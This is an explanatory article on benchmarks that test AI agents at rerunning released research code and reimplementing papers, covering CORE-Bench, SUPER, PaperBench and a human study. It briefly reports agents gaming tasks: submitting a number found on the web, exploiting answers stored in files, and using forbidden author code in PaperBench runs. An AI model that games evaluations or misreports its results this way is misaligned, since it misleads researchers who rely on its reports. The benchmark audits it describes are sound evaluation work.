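# Rerunning authors' code and reimplementing papers from scratch as tests of AI agents

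## Two ways to reproduce a paper, and why AI agents are tested on them

A typical machine learning paper describes a method and reports its scores on standard tests. Readers can check a score in two ways. They can run the code and data that the authors released, or they can write their own program from the paper's description without using the authors' code. In both cases, they check whether they get the same score. Researchers have done both by hand for years. Since about 2024, they have also set both tasks as tests for AI agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files over many steps. The aim is to find out how much of a researcher's work an agent can do.

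In a rerunning task, the agent receives the authors' code and data and must run the code and report specified results. In a reimplementation task, the agent receives the paper but not the authors' code, and must write code that carries out the method. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released everything and 12% of the papers without code.

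### One result, posed both ways

*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on small devices that can run a model but cannot compute the gradients that ordinary training needs. The method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adjusts only 512 numbers, which shift the phrase ("a photo of a", followed by a class name) that CLIP compares with each picture. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes, the paper reports a test accuracy of 79.42% for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Salunkhe and colleagues chose that figure, in a 16-shot configuration (sixteen labelled training images per class), as the target for one of the hundred papers in their benchmark.

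They pose it as a rerunning task because the SharpZO code is public. The right-hand column below only illustrates how the same result would look as a reimplementation task.

| | Rerunning SharpZO | Reimplementing SharpZO |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Yes | Yes |
| The authors' repository, with the training script | Yes | No |
| EuroSAT images and pretrained CLIP weights | Yes | Yes (both are public) |
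| Target | 79.42% test accuracy | 79.42% test accuracy |
| Work in between | Install the software, find the right settings, run the script | Write the method and the evaluation, then run them |
| What the agent hands in | The accuracy it measured, the command that produced it, logs, and a list of any changes to the code | Its own code, the accuracy it measured, the command that produced it, and logs |

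Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that running the experiment takes about four minutes (0.07 hours) on an H100, a data-centre GPU. So nearly all the difference between the two columns is in the code.

An agent with the repository still has to install the authors' software, resolve version conflicts, and work out from the paper and the repository which settings belong to EuroSAT. Salunkhe and colleagues supply no prepared software environment, and they show the agent the target accuracy without the configuration that produced it.

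An agent without the repository has to write the method, which has two stages. The first draws 40 random candidates for the 512 numbers, measures CLIP's error on the training images for each, and moves the search towards the better ones. It also pushes each candidate in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so that the search favours regions where small changes do little harm. The second stage refines the result step by step, using an estimate of the gradient:

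$$\hat{\nabla}\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(w+\mu\,\Omega u)-\mathcal{L}(w-\mu\,\Omega u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

Here $w$ stands for the 512 numbers, $\mathcal{L}$ for the error, $u$ for a random direction, $\mu$ for a small step, and $\Omega$ for a mask that switches off half of the 512 numbers. The program measures the error a little to either side of the current point and calculates the slope. Yang and colleagues give pseudocode and a table of settings, so the description is fairly complete, but parts of it still need interpretation. For instance, their formula for $\Omega$ gives a score for each number, not an on-off mask. A reader has to combine the scores with a "pruning ratio" of 0.5, listed in an appendix, to get the mask.

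A reproduced number counts as a match if it falls within a set tolerance of the reference number. Where a paper states no tolerance, Salunkhe and colleagues accept a value within 5% of the reported one, in relative terms. For SharpZO, that would allow a result as low as about 75.4%. Yang and colleagues ran a variant with a standard pruning rule in place of their new one, and it got 76.12%. An agent could therefore leave out one of the paper's new ideas and still match the reported result. This hardly matters for a rerunning task, since the authors' code already contains the idea. In a reimplementation task, a matching number does not prove that the agent built the right method, so someone has to check the code as well.

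### Scaffolds, benchmarks and graders

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps its history and runs its loop of actions, and it affects the outcome a lot. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, found that GPT-5.4 did better at reproducing social-science results inside a scaffold called OpenCode than inside two others, so a score measures the model and scaffold together. How much a system must decide for itself to count as an agent is partly a matter of definition. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, reserve the name "autonomous research agent" for a system that chooses the next action in at least one stage of research, with no human making that choice.

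A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, which lets people compare agents. If the answer is a single number, a short program can score it. Code that an agent wrote from scratch is harder to score, so evaluators often use a rubric, a weighted list or tree of requirements that allows partial credit. A second language model, called a model judge, often does the grading.

Contamination is the presence of a test's papers, code or answers in a model's training data. A recent model asked to reimplement SharpZO may partly reproduce the public repository from its training data. Salunkhe and colleagues concede that every agent they tested is newer than the papers in their benchmark and may have been trained on the released code.

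### Reproduction, replication and who means what

Most authors call these activities reproduction or replication, but they disagree on which is which. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the AutoExperiment benchmark, uses "reproduction" for running existing code and "replication" for writing it from scratch.

That matches the current usage of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (ACM, 2020) defines version 1.1 of the badges. A paper earns "Results Reproduced" if outsiders get its result by running the authors' own artifacts, such as their code. It earns "Results Replicated" if they get the result with artifacts they built themselves, "completely independently". The ACM swapped the meanings of the two words in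 May 2020 to agree with other sciences. It did not change the badges on existing documents, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

Many social scientists draw the line somewhere else. In a scheme by Dreber and Johannesson, which Kohler and colleagues adopt, the data decide. Any check on the original data is a test of reproducibility, and replicability concerns whether similar methods give the same finding on new data. Reproducibility then has three types:

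- rerunning the authors' code on the same data;
- rebuilding the analysis from the information in the paper, again on the same data;
- testing whether the result survives other reasonable choices of analysis.

So Kim and colleagues would call reimplementing SharpZO and running it on EuroSAT a replication of the paper, while Kohler and colleagues would call it a reproduction. A reimplementation that reuses data the original authors collected themselves fits neither of the ACM's definitions exactly, because the ACM's guidance for reviewers, *Artifact Review and Badging*, lists input datasets among an author's artifacts.

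The terms "rerunning" and "reimplementation" avoid the dispute because they specify whether the agent runs the existing code or writes its own. From here on, "reproducing" a result means obtaining it again by either method.

### The same checks by human hands

Both practices are older than AI agents. On the rerunning side, Collberg and Proebsting tried in 2016 to execute the code from 601 papers in computer systems research, according to *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024). Having the files does not guarantee success. In the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, experts with both code and data still failed on over a third of the papers, a figure that comes from the newsletter post AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*

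*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest reimplementation effort, in which Raff alone tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using the authors' code. He excluded a paper if he had seen its code before he succeeded. He counted a paper as reproduced when his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he was fairly lenient about the size of an improvement, so a claimed 700-fold speed-up passed if he measured 300-fold. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers (63.5%).

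Raff called the property he was testing independent reproducibility, and argued that a scientifically complete paper should have it. If nobody can get the result without the authors' code, the paper may explain too little, omit a small but important detail, or describe something other than what the code does. Raff recalls failures caused by ambiguous notation, omitted steps, gradients he had to derive himself, and missing hyperparameters (settings that a researcher fixes before training). He contacted authors about 50 papers and got replies about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the 24 whose authors never answered. Raff mentions other explanations, for example that a reply made him try harder, but the authors seem to have known much of what their papers left out. An agent being tested on a benchmark usually can't ask them.

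He also found no significant relationship between whether a paper's code was released and whether he could reproduce the paper without it. Authors who release working code do not seem to write noticeably more complete papers, which is some evidence that the two checks test different things.

The 63.5% is not a general rate for human experts, because Raff did all the attempts himself, on topics that interested him, and a sizeable share of the papers described well-known algorithms for which lecture notes existed. He also had plenty of time, and his longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. Researchers on a tighter schedule did worse without code. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), a team allowed itself 40 hours for each of 22 AI studies. Of the seven studies that shared both code and data, the team reproduced five fully and one partially.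 Of the other fifteen, it reproduced one fully and four partially.

Rerunning code tests whether the released files produce the reported numbers. It cannot show that the written description is adequate, and it repeats any mistakes in the code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a program that trains on test data. Reading the paper would not reveal the flaw, and a rerun would presumably return the same inflated score. The ACM, in version 1.0 of its *Artifact Review and Badging* policy, called this kind of check weak but an important first step.

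Reimplementing a paper tests whether its written description is sufficient. Kohler and colleagues say this matters because scientists communicate through publications and not through code. A successful reimplementation is stronger evidence than a successful rerun, because two programs written independently are unlikely to share the same bug. A failure is much harder to interpret. The paper may have omitted something, the authors' code may differ from their text (which Hicsonmez and colleagues describe as not uncommon), or the person doing the work may have made a mistake.

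### Why evaluators gave both jobs to AI agents

Reproducing a paper requires a lot of ordinary research engineering, such as installing software, debugging and running experiments, and the evaluator knows in advance what the answer should be. Many other tests of machine learning skill let the agent use any method that scores well. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that such tests do not show whether an agent can carry out a prescribed method and reach the number reported for it.

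Testing agents on rerunning code also has a practical motive. The AI Snake Oil post announced CORE-Bench, a benchmark of rerunning tasks. The benchmark's creators hoped that automating this work would help reviewers find flaws, let journals and conferences verify papers, and save researchers time when they need an older method as a baseline. AI systems that do research add to the results that need checking. Ding and colleagues examined 24 such systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

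Reimplementation tasks bear more directly on whether AI can do AI research, because an agent that can turn the description of a method into a working experiment has a good part of what it would need to try out a new idea. Salunkhe and colleagues note that people discuss reproduction as a prerequisite for the original research that a self-improving AI system would have to do, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both report having agents do more and more of the work of running experiments. PaperBench tests reimplementation by having agents rebuild 20 papers from a 2024 conference without the authors' code. Reimplementation also matters because many papers come without code. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at five leading conferences and found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell at all of them in 2025. When a paper's code isn't released, anyone who wants to reproduce the result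 has to write the program themselves.

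## Rerunning tasks, where the agent gets the authors' code and data

When authors release their code, someone still has to make it run. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first benchmarks to test whether an AI agent can do this from start to finish. The paper reported that its best agent completed about one in five of the hardest tasks. By 2026 the best agents completed nearly all of them, though the benchmark had changed by then.

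### How CORE-Bench works

The benchmark covers 90 papers: 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. All the code is in Python or R. Siegel and colleagues took the papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish capsules, each packaging a paper's code, data and software dependencies. They chose CodeOcean because its capsules generally run with little effort, while checking whether an arbitrary paper reproduces can take hours. They then filtered 5,090 capsules down to 90. Each capsule had to include a README file with instructions, start with a fairly simple command, finish in under 45 minutes, take up less than 10 GB and give nearly the same results every time. The team also had to get it running on their own machines.

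They then wrote 181 questions about the outputs, between one and eight per paper. For example, the agent has to report a neural network's test accuracy after the tenth round of training for one paper, and read a correlation off a plot of indoor air quality for another. The agent writes its answers into a file and a program marks them. A task counts only if every answer is right. Each task has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing.

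The reference answers come from the team's own runs of the code, so an agent passes if its result matches the code's output, even if the published paper has a different number. But in the SharpZO task, the target was the number in the paper.

Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. The questions stay the same and the materials change.

| Level | What the agent receives | What the agent has to do |
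|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | The code and data, a Dockerfile and instructions for using it | Run the Docker command, then find the answers |
| Hard | The code, the data and the README | Install the software, work out the right command, run it, then find the answers |

A Dockerfile contains instructions that the program Docker uses to build the whole software environment automatically. Without it, the agent has to work out which packages and versions the code needs. The Hard level is closest to what a researcher faces with a stranger's repository, and most later scores are for this level.

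Some programs give slightly different numbers each time, although this affects only 17 of the 181 questions. To set a tolerance, Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. If the three results have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

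where $t \approx 4.30$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The interval therefore reaches about five standard deviations to either side. If three runs gave accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, an agent could report anything from about 76% to 86%. It is this wide because three runs are weak evidence of how much a program varies. If all three runs agree exactly, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. That made the marking very strict for most questions, and it later caused trouble.

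### One Hard task, step by step

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, went back over the benchmark and published what different agents did on the same tasks. One capsule contains a classification program written with PyTorch, a machine learning library. The agent has to run it and report its AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The job goes roughly like this:

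1. Find the data. The input folder holds links to the data files. In two of the six runs described, the links pointed to the directory of some other agent run, so they led nowhere useful.
2. Install PyTorch and start the authors' demo script.
3. Work out why it crashes. The script loads its data with 16 helper processes, which communicate through sockets. A socket of this kind has an address that looks like a file path and can be at most 108 bytes long. The agent's working folder sat so deep in the file system that the address exceeded the limit.
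4. Set the number of helper processes to zero, so that the main program loads the data itself. This leaves the paper's method alone.
5. Run the script to the end and submit the AUC.

The six runs combined two models with four scaffolds. CORE-Agent comes from the benchmark's creators, OpenCode is open source, and Codex CLI and Claude Code are the scaffolds OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models.

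| Model and scaffold | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent | Left the broken links alone, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition | Fail |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | Hit the crash, traced it to the socket path, set the helpers to zero and reran | Pass |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | Hit the same crash and applied the same fix | Pass |
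| Claude Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent | Deleted the broken links and made new ones, then lowered the number of helpers before any crash occurred | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | Found the fix and computed the correct AUC, but ran out of time before submitting it | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCode | Hit the crash, fixed it and finished in 35 messages, the fewest of the six | Pass |

Both obstacles are unrelated to the science in the paper and seem to come from how the test laid out the files. Researchers run into similar problems when they move code between machines, so it's reasonable to test for them, but an agent can pass this task while understanding very little about the classifier. Both agents failed, but GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent never reproduced anything, while Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the right number when the 45-minute limit expired.

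### Scores in 2024

Siegel and colleagues tested two scaffolds, the general-purpose AutoGPT and CORE-Agent, which is AutoGPT with a few days' worth of changes. The changes were hints, such as to install the dependencies before running anything, and an automatic check that the answer file has the right format. The researchers used 45 of the papers to develop the agent and measured these scores on the other 45.

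| Scaffold and model (2024) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The best agent scored almost as well when it had to run the code through Docker as when it only had to read the code's output. Without the Dockerfile, its score fell by 36 percentage points. So the main obstacle in 2024 was installing the software and finding the right command. The agent also had trouble reading results, especially in figures. On the Easy level, it answered 88% of the text questions correctly but only 59% of those about images.

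The agents were also inconsistent. In three attempts at each Hard task, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved 31% of the tasks at least once but only 9% every time. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task lifted its score on the development papers only from 26% to 31%, because an agent that was stuck usually stayed stuck.

### SUPER: repositories that few people use

CodeOcean capsules are tidier than most research code. *SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses repositories that are often poorly documented. Its median repository had 14 stars on GitHub, where most researchers publish code, while comparable benchmarks used repositories with thousands.

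In many of SUPER's problems, the agent has to run the authors' code on a dataset or model that the documentation doesn't mention, which means editing the code that loads the data. To keep computing costs down, each experiment runs in under ten minutes without a GPU, for example by loading only the first ten examples of a dataset. The target is therefore a number that hired experts got from the same cut-down experiment, and it usually isn't in the paper. Whenever an expert had to make a choice that the task left open, Bogin and colleagues added that choice to the instructions so that two agents working correctly would get the same answer.

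The main set has 45 complete problems. A second set has 152 sub-problems, each made by deleting one part of an expert's solution and asking the agent to fill the gap. GPT-4o wrote a third set of 604 problems for developing agents, where the only check is whether a script runs without errors. In the first two sets, agents get partial credit for each value they report that is within 0.01 of the correct one. A separate score counts "landmarks", which are signs of progress such as a message that training has finished.

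The best agent, GPT-4o in a scaffold called SWE-Agent, scored 16.3% on the complete problems and 46.1% on the sub-problems. It often made partial progress, reaching 36.8% of the landmarks on the complete problems and 74.9% on the sub-problems. Agents did best when they had an error message to respond to. They solved 73% of the sub-problems about making code run without a GPU, but only 27% of those about preparing data.

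Scores had more than doubled a year later. In *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 scored 41% on the complete problems and GPT-5 mini scored 37%, both using a simple scaffold called ReAct. No other agent tested reached 25%. In April 2026, the *AstaBench update* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reported that the top scores for coding and execution, the category that includes SUPER, had again risen substantially, with GPT-5.5 in the lead. Ai2 reported the gain only for the whole category, so it is unclear how much of it came from SUPER.

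### How CORE-Bench went from 21% to "solved"

For most of 2025, progress on CORE-Bench looked slow. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran that year's models on the 45 Hard test papers. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, GPT-4.1 scored 33.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 28.9%, GPT-5 26.7% and DeepSeek R1 6.7%. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, Princeton University's public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest with that scaffold, at 51.1%. By these figures, GPT-5 was only about five points better than GPT-4o had been a year earlier.

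That impression was badly wrong. In November 2025, the Princeton group tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, and it scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. He also found grading errors. After checking by hand, the group accepted the model's answers on eight tasks that the grading program had marked wrong and dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, announced the result in December 2025 in a note titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

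Some of these marking errors came from the tolerance formula. When all three reference runs agreed exactly, the interval had no width, and the program rejected answers that differed only because computers round long decimals differently. Other questions were ambiguous, and the program rejected answers based on valid readings of them.

### The audit: 15 faulty tasks and 20 with shortcuts

Nadgir and colleagues then audited the Hard level systematically. They used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search the logs of an agent's actions for specified behaviour, and they read the logs of every task that failed or was flagged themselves. They checked whether the agent had actually done the work correctly in each failed task, and whether it had really reproduced the result in each successful one.

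They found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had faulty marking. In one of these, an accuracy appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure, but the marking program accepted only the rounded value. Four tasks were unsolvable, for instance because a dataset had disappeared, and three had faulty or unclear questions. In the last, the question was about the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer was the lowest.

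In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. Often the result was already in a file that came with the capsule. For one question, an agent could find the number of counter-arguments in a dataset by counting the matching rows with a single command. In another task, an agent could guess which label belonged to the blue line in a plot, because the plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order. The auditors didn't object when an agent ran only the part of the code it needed.

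Of the 45 tasks, 31 had some problem. The team removed 16 of them, repaired the other 15 and added ten new ones, so CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39 tasks. They also loosened the marking to allow for rounding and, on a few questions, for more than one right answer.

Many faults went unnoticed for over a year, partly because most agents in 2024 got stuck while installing software. A marking error only shows up when an agent submits a right answer and loses the point, and with top scores around 20% that didn't happen often. Some faults also take many runs to find. One task had given the same answer in all three reference runs. After several agents failed it for no apparent reason, the team ran the script twice more and found that the answer varied.

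Nadgir and colleagues likewise say that weaker agents didn't take the shortcuts because they didn't get far enough. This is less convincing for answers stored in files, since an agent can open a file without installing anything. Siegel and colleagues also report that at least one agent was already looking for help elsewhere in 2024, when it tried to create an account on CodeOcean to look up the missing software requirements. It failed because it couldn't load the page properly, and the researchers have since blocked the site.

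### Scores on the corrected benchmark

Closing the shortcuts did not lower the scores. On v1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks. The runners-up, all OpenAI models in Codex CLI, tied at 97.4%, each missing one task. With so few tasks, that difference is not meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval for 97.4% runs from 86.8% to 99.5%. Newer models have come out since, but they have almost no room to do better on this test.

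The results also hold in other fields. Nadgir and colleagues built a second suite of 19 tasks, with ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve agents, all using Codex CLI, scored between 84.2% and 100% on it, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning setting) both scoring 100%.

Even when agents score well on average, a user needs to know when a particular run has gone wrong. Five agents, each run five more times on v1.1, passed 93% of the time on average. When the researchers asked afterwards for the agents' confidence, it averaged 32%. Reported confidence was hardly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it was useless for picking out the failures.

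A larger caveat is that humans had already managed to run the code for every paper in CORE-Bench. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias. Siegel and colleagues left out irreproducible papers on purpose because they wanted to test agents, not papers. But irreproducible papers are common in real collections. Their survey of earlier studies includes 1,008 reproduction attempts in finance, 484 of which failed even though the data and code were available. REPRO-Bench deals with this by including both social science papers that reproduce well and ones that don't, and the agent has to rate each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4.

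### How much depends on the scaffold

On v1.1, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI. The model and the tasks were the same. Nadgir and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds each:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (medium effort) | 84.6% (high effort) | 94.9% (medium), 97.4% (high) |
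| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

No scaffold is best for every model. CORE-Agent gave both the worst score in the table and the only perfect one. Time limits may be part of the reason, since agents in CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the others had 45 minutes. Opus 4.6 failed three tasks in Claude Code, and at least one of those failures, on the PyTorch capsule, was a timeout. But the time limit can't explain GPT-5.4's poor result, because it also had five hours. It tended to abandon the authors' code and look for the answer in other ways.

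A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solvable in at least one of the scaffolds. Scores can also depend on the scaffold's version. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.

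The reasons for such a large effect aren't well understood. Kapoor suggests in the note that developers may now tune their models to work in their own scaffolds, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may get in the way of stronger ones. Neither explanation covers every case, since Opus 4.1 scored nine points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

All this makes it hard to judge models' progress from their CORE-Bench scores. GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Agent on the original benchmark in 2025, and 84.6% with Codex CLI on v1.1 in 2026. Much of that gap is presumably due to the scaffold, but the tasks and the marking changed too. Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the original and 82.1% on v1.1, both times with CORE-Agent. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and a score on either is hard to interpret without knowing which scaffold was used.

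### People working with and without an agent

A benchmark score doesn't measure how much time an agent would save a researcher, so Nadgir and colleagues tested this in a small randomised study. They picked one published result as the target from each of 20 papers, ten that had won awards at machine learning conferences and ten from social science. Unlike CORE-Bench, the study did not require that someone had already reproduced the papers, and the team deliberately included two social science papers that earlier checkers could not reproduce perfectly.

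Five evaluators, all with master's degrees in data science, each worked on ten papers, five with an agent and five without. Each of the 50 sessions was limited to three hours. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at the highest reasoning setting. It was told to leave the scientific logic of the code unchanged, and to stop and ask for help after two or three failed attempts at the same problem. In the sessions without the agent, evaluators could search the web but not use generative AI.

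Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster, so the analysis has to separate these effects from that of the agent. The researchers fitted the model

$$\log(\text{duration}) = \alpha + \beta\,U + \gamma_{\text{paper}} + \delta_{\text{evaluator}} + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is 1 for an unaided session and 0 otherwise. The $\gamma$ and $\delta$ terms absorb the differences between papers and between evaluators. They estimated $\beta$ at 0.7485, and since $e^{0.7485} \approx 2.11$, unaided sessions lasted about 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true ratio is probably above 2.11, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the others did.

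In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything itself once the evaluator had started it. In the other six, it needed some help. In one, the agent had run the code on the wrong sample of the data. In another, it calculated that training all 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days, and it stopped to ask what to do. The evaluator and the agent agreed to use models the authors had already trained.

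The agent made people faster, but the evidence that it made them more successful is weak.

| Outcome | With the agent | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the paper | 15 | 11 |
| Within the tolerance | 3 | 4 |
| Failure | 7 | 10 |

In five of the ten unaided failures, the session ran out of time. The assisted sessions matched the paper only 72% of the time, although the same model, scaffold and reasoning setting had scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1. The most likely reason is that the target here was the number in the paper, and nobody had confirmed beforehand that the released code would produce it. For two of the 20 papers, no session matched the target.

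The study has clear limits. All five evaluators co-wrote the paper and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations may have affected how they worked. The study used award-winning papers, which may come with better code than most. The team picked only results they expected to take less than 45 minutes of computing, which excludes a lot of machine learning. The study measured time, but researchers who rerun code by hand also learn how it works, and that may matter more than the hours saved if they plan to build on the method.

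## Reimplementation tasks, where the agent gets only the paper

The best-known test of reimplementation is PaperBench, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2025. The best agent in their main experiment scored 21.0%. Newer agents have scored above 70%, but on a variant that grades the code without running it.

### How PaperBench is built

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) singled out as "Spotlight" or "Oral" papers. They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning, robustness and probabilistic methods. The team excluded papers that gave too little detail to follow, needed several machines for training, depended on closed models such as GPT-4, or required new data from human participants. They then approached 42 authors, 20 of whom agreed to help. These papers are therefore probably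 easier to reimplement than a random sample from the conference.

Each paper has its own rubric, structured as a tree. The single requirement at the top is that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. The team split this into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. For example, one paper introduces a reinforcement learning method called FRE, and one requirement in its rubric is that the encoder network sorts rewards into 32 bins. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these smallest requirements in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper, but every paper counts equally towards the overall score.

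The agent also gets help that an ordinary reader wouldn't have. While working on the rubrics, each paper's authors cleared up ambiguities in it, and Starace and colleagues put these clarifications into an addendum for the agent. The addendum also lists parts of the paper the agent can ignore. This help may matter a lot, since Raff did far better on papers whose authors answered his questions.

### The ban on the authors' code

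Agents may browse the internet but may not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues wanted to measure whether an agent can write and run complex experiments from scratch, rather than "the ability to use existing research code", which they say CORE-Bench already covers.

To enforce the ban, the team wrote a blacklist for each paper, listing the addresses of the authors' repository and any reimplementations online. After each run, a simple program searches the agent's logs for these addresses, and a person reviews any matches. Ten of the 646 runs had used a forbidden source, and the team set their scores to zero. Six of those runs were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek R1 and one by GPT-4o.

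Searching the logs can't detect code that a model remembers from its training data. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought such memorization was unlikely to have affected their results because the papers were so recent, but they warned that it could become a problem for later models. Most of the repositories have now been public for about two years, so a model trained in 2026 may well have seen them.

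### One attempt, from the paper to the mark

1. Reading. The agent starts on a machine with one A10 GPU, the paper, the addendum and a set of instructions. It doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out for itself which results matter. Experiments that appear only in the paper's appendix don't count. If the main text describes an experiment and the appendix gives the settings, the agent still has to find them.
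2. Designing the codebase. The agent decides which experiments to attempt first and what they have in common, such as a data loader or a training loop. PaperBench has no fixed time limit, but Starace and colleagues stopped their agents after 12 hours.
3. Writing and testing. The agent writes the code, downloads datasets and pretrained models, and tries things out. It has $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in case an experiment needs them.
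4. Writing the reproduction script. The agent has to supply a file called `reproduce.sh` that installs the necessary software, runs the experiments and saves the results. It hands this in with the rest of its code, in a repository of at most 1 GB.
5. The clean run. The evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there. Results from the agent's own session earn nothing unless the script produces them again. This exposes programs that only work on the machine where the agent wrote them, and it makes it harder to pass off typed-in numbers as results.
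6. Grading. A model judge takes the smallest requirements one at a time. For each, it gets the paper, the addendum and the most relevant files from the submission, and it answers pass or fail with a reason.

Starace and colleagues used a model as the judge because a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. Their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost about $66 per attempt. To test its reliability, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the marks. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found, was 0.83. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random marking scores 0.49. The judge scored highest on requirements about results (0.94) and lowest on those about code (0.72).

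### How the marks add up

The smallest requirements come in three types, and the judge sees different evidence for each.

| Type | What the judge decides | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Whether the source code contains a correct implementation | Documentation, source code, reproduction script |
| Execution | Whether the clean run carried out this step | The same, plus the log of the clean run |
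| Result Match | Whether the outcome agrees with the paper | Documentation, reproduction script, log, and the files that the run produced |

The goal is to match the paper's results, and a rubric could test for that with Result Match requirements alone. Starace and colleagues added requirements about code and execution so that an agent gets partial credit for progress towards a result. The whole benchmark has 3,674 requirements about code, 4,076 about execution and only 566 about results.

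The judge doesn't see the source code when it marks a result, so a program that just wrote the paper's numbers into a file might earn the marks for results, although it should lose those for code. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in so large a rubric.

Every requirement has a weight that reflects its importance compared with its neighbours in the tree. A smallest requirement scores 1 or 0. Any requirement above it gets the weighted average of the requirements directly below:

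$$s(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, s(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

Here $s(v)$ is the score of requirement $v$, and the sums run over the requirements $c$ directly below it, with weights $w_c$. The score at the top of the tree is the score for the paper.

A very small rubric for SharpZO, which isn't one of the 20 papers, could have two branches. Branch A covers the method and has weight 2, and branch B covers the accuracy on EuroSAT and has weight 3. Suppose an agent implements everything except the mask, and its script crashes on the clean machine because it never installs one of the packages.

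| Branch | Requirement | Type | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The first stage draws 40 candidates and moves towards the better ones | Code | 1 | 1 |
| A | The first stage pushes each candidate in the direction of growing error | Code | 1 | 1 |
| A | The second stage estimates the gradient from two measurements | Code | 1 | 1 |
| A | A mask switches off half of the 512 numbers | Code | 1 | 0 |
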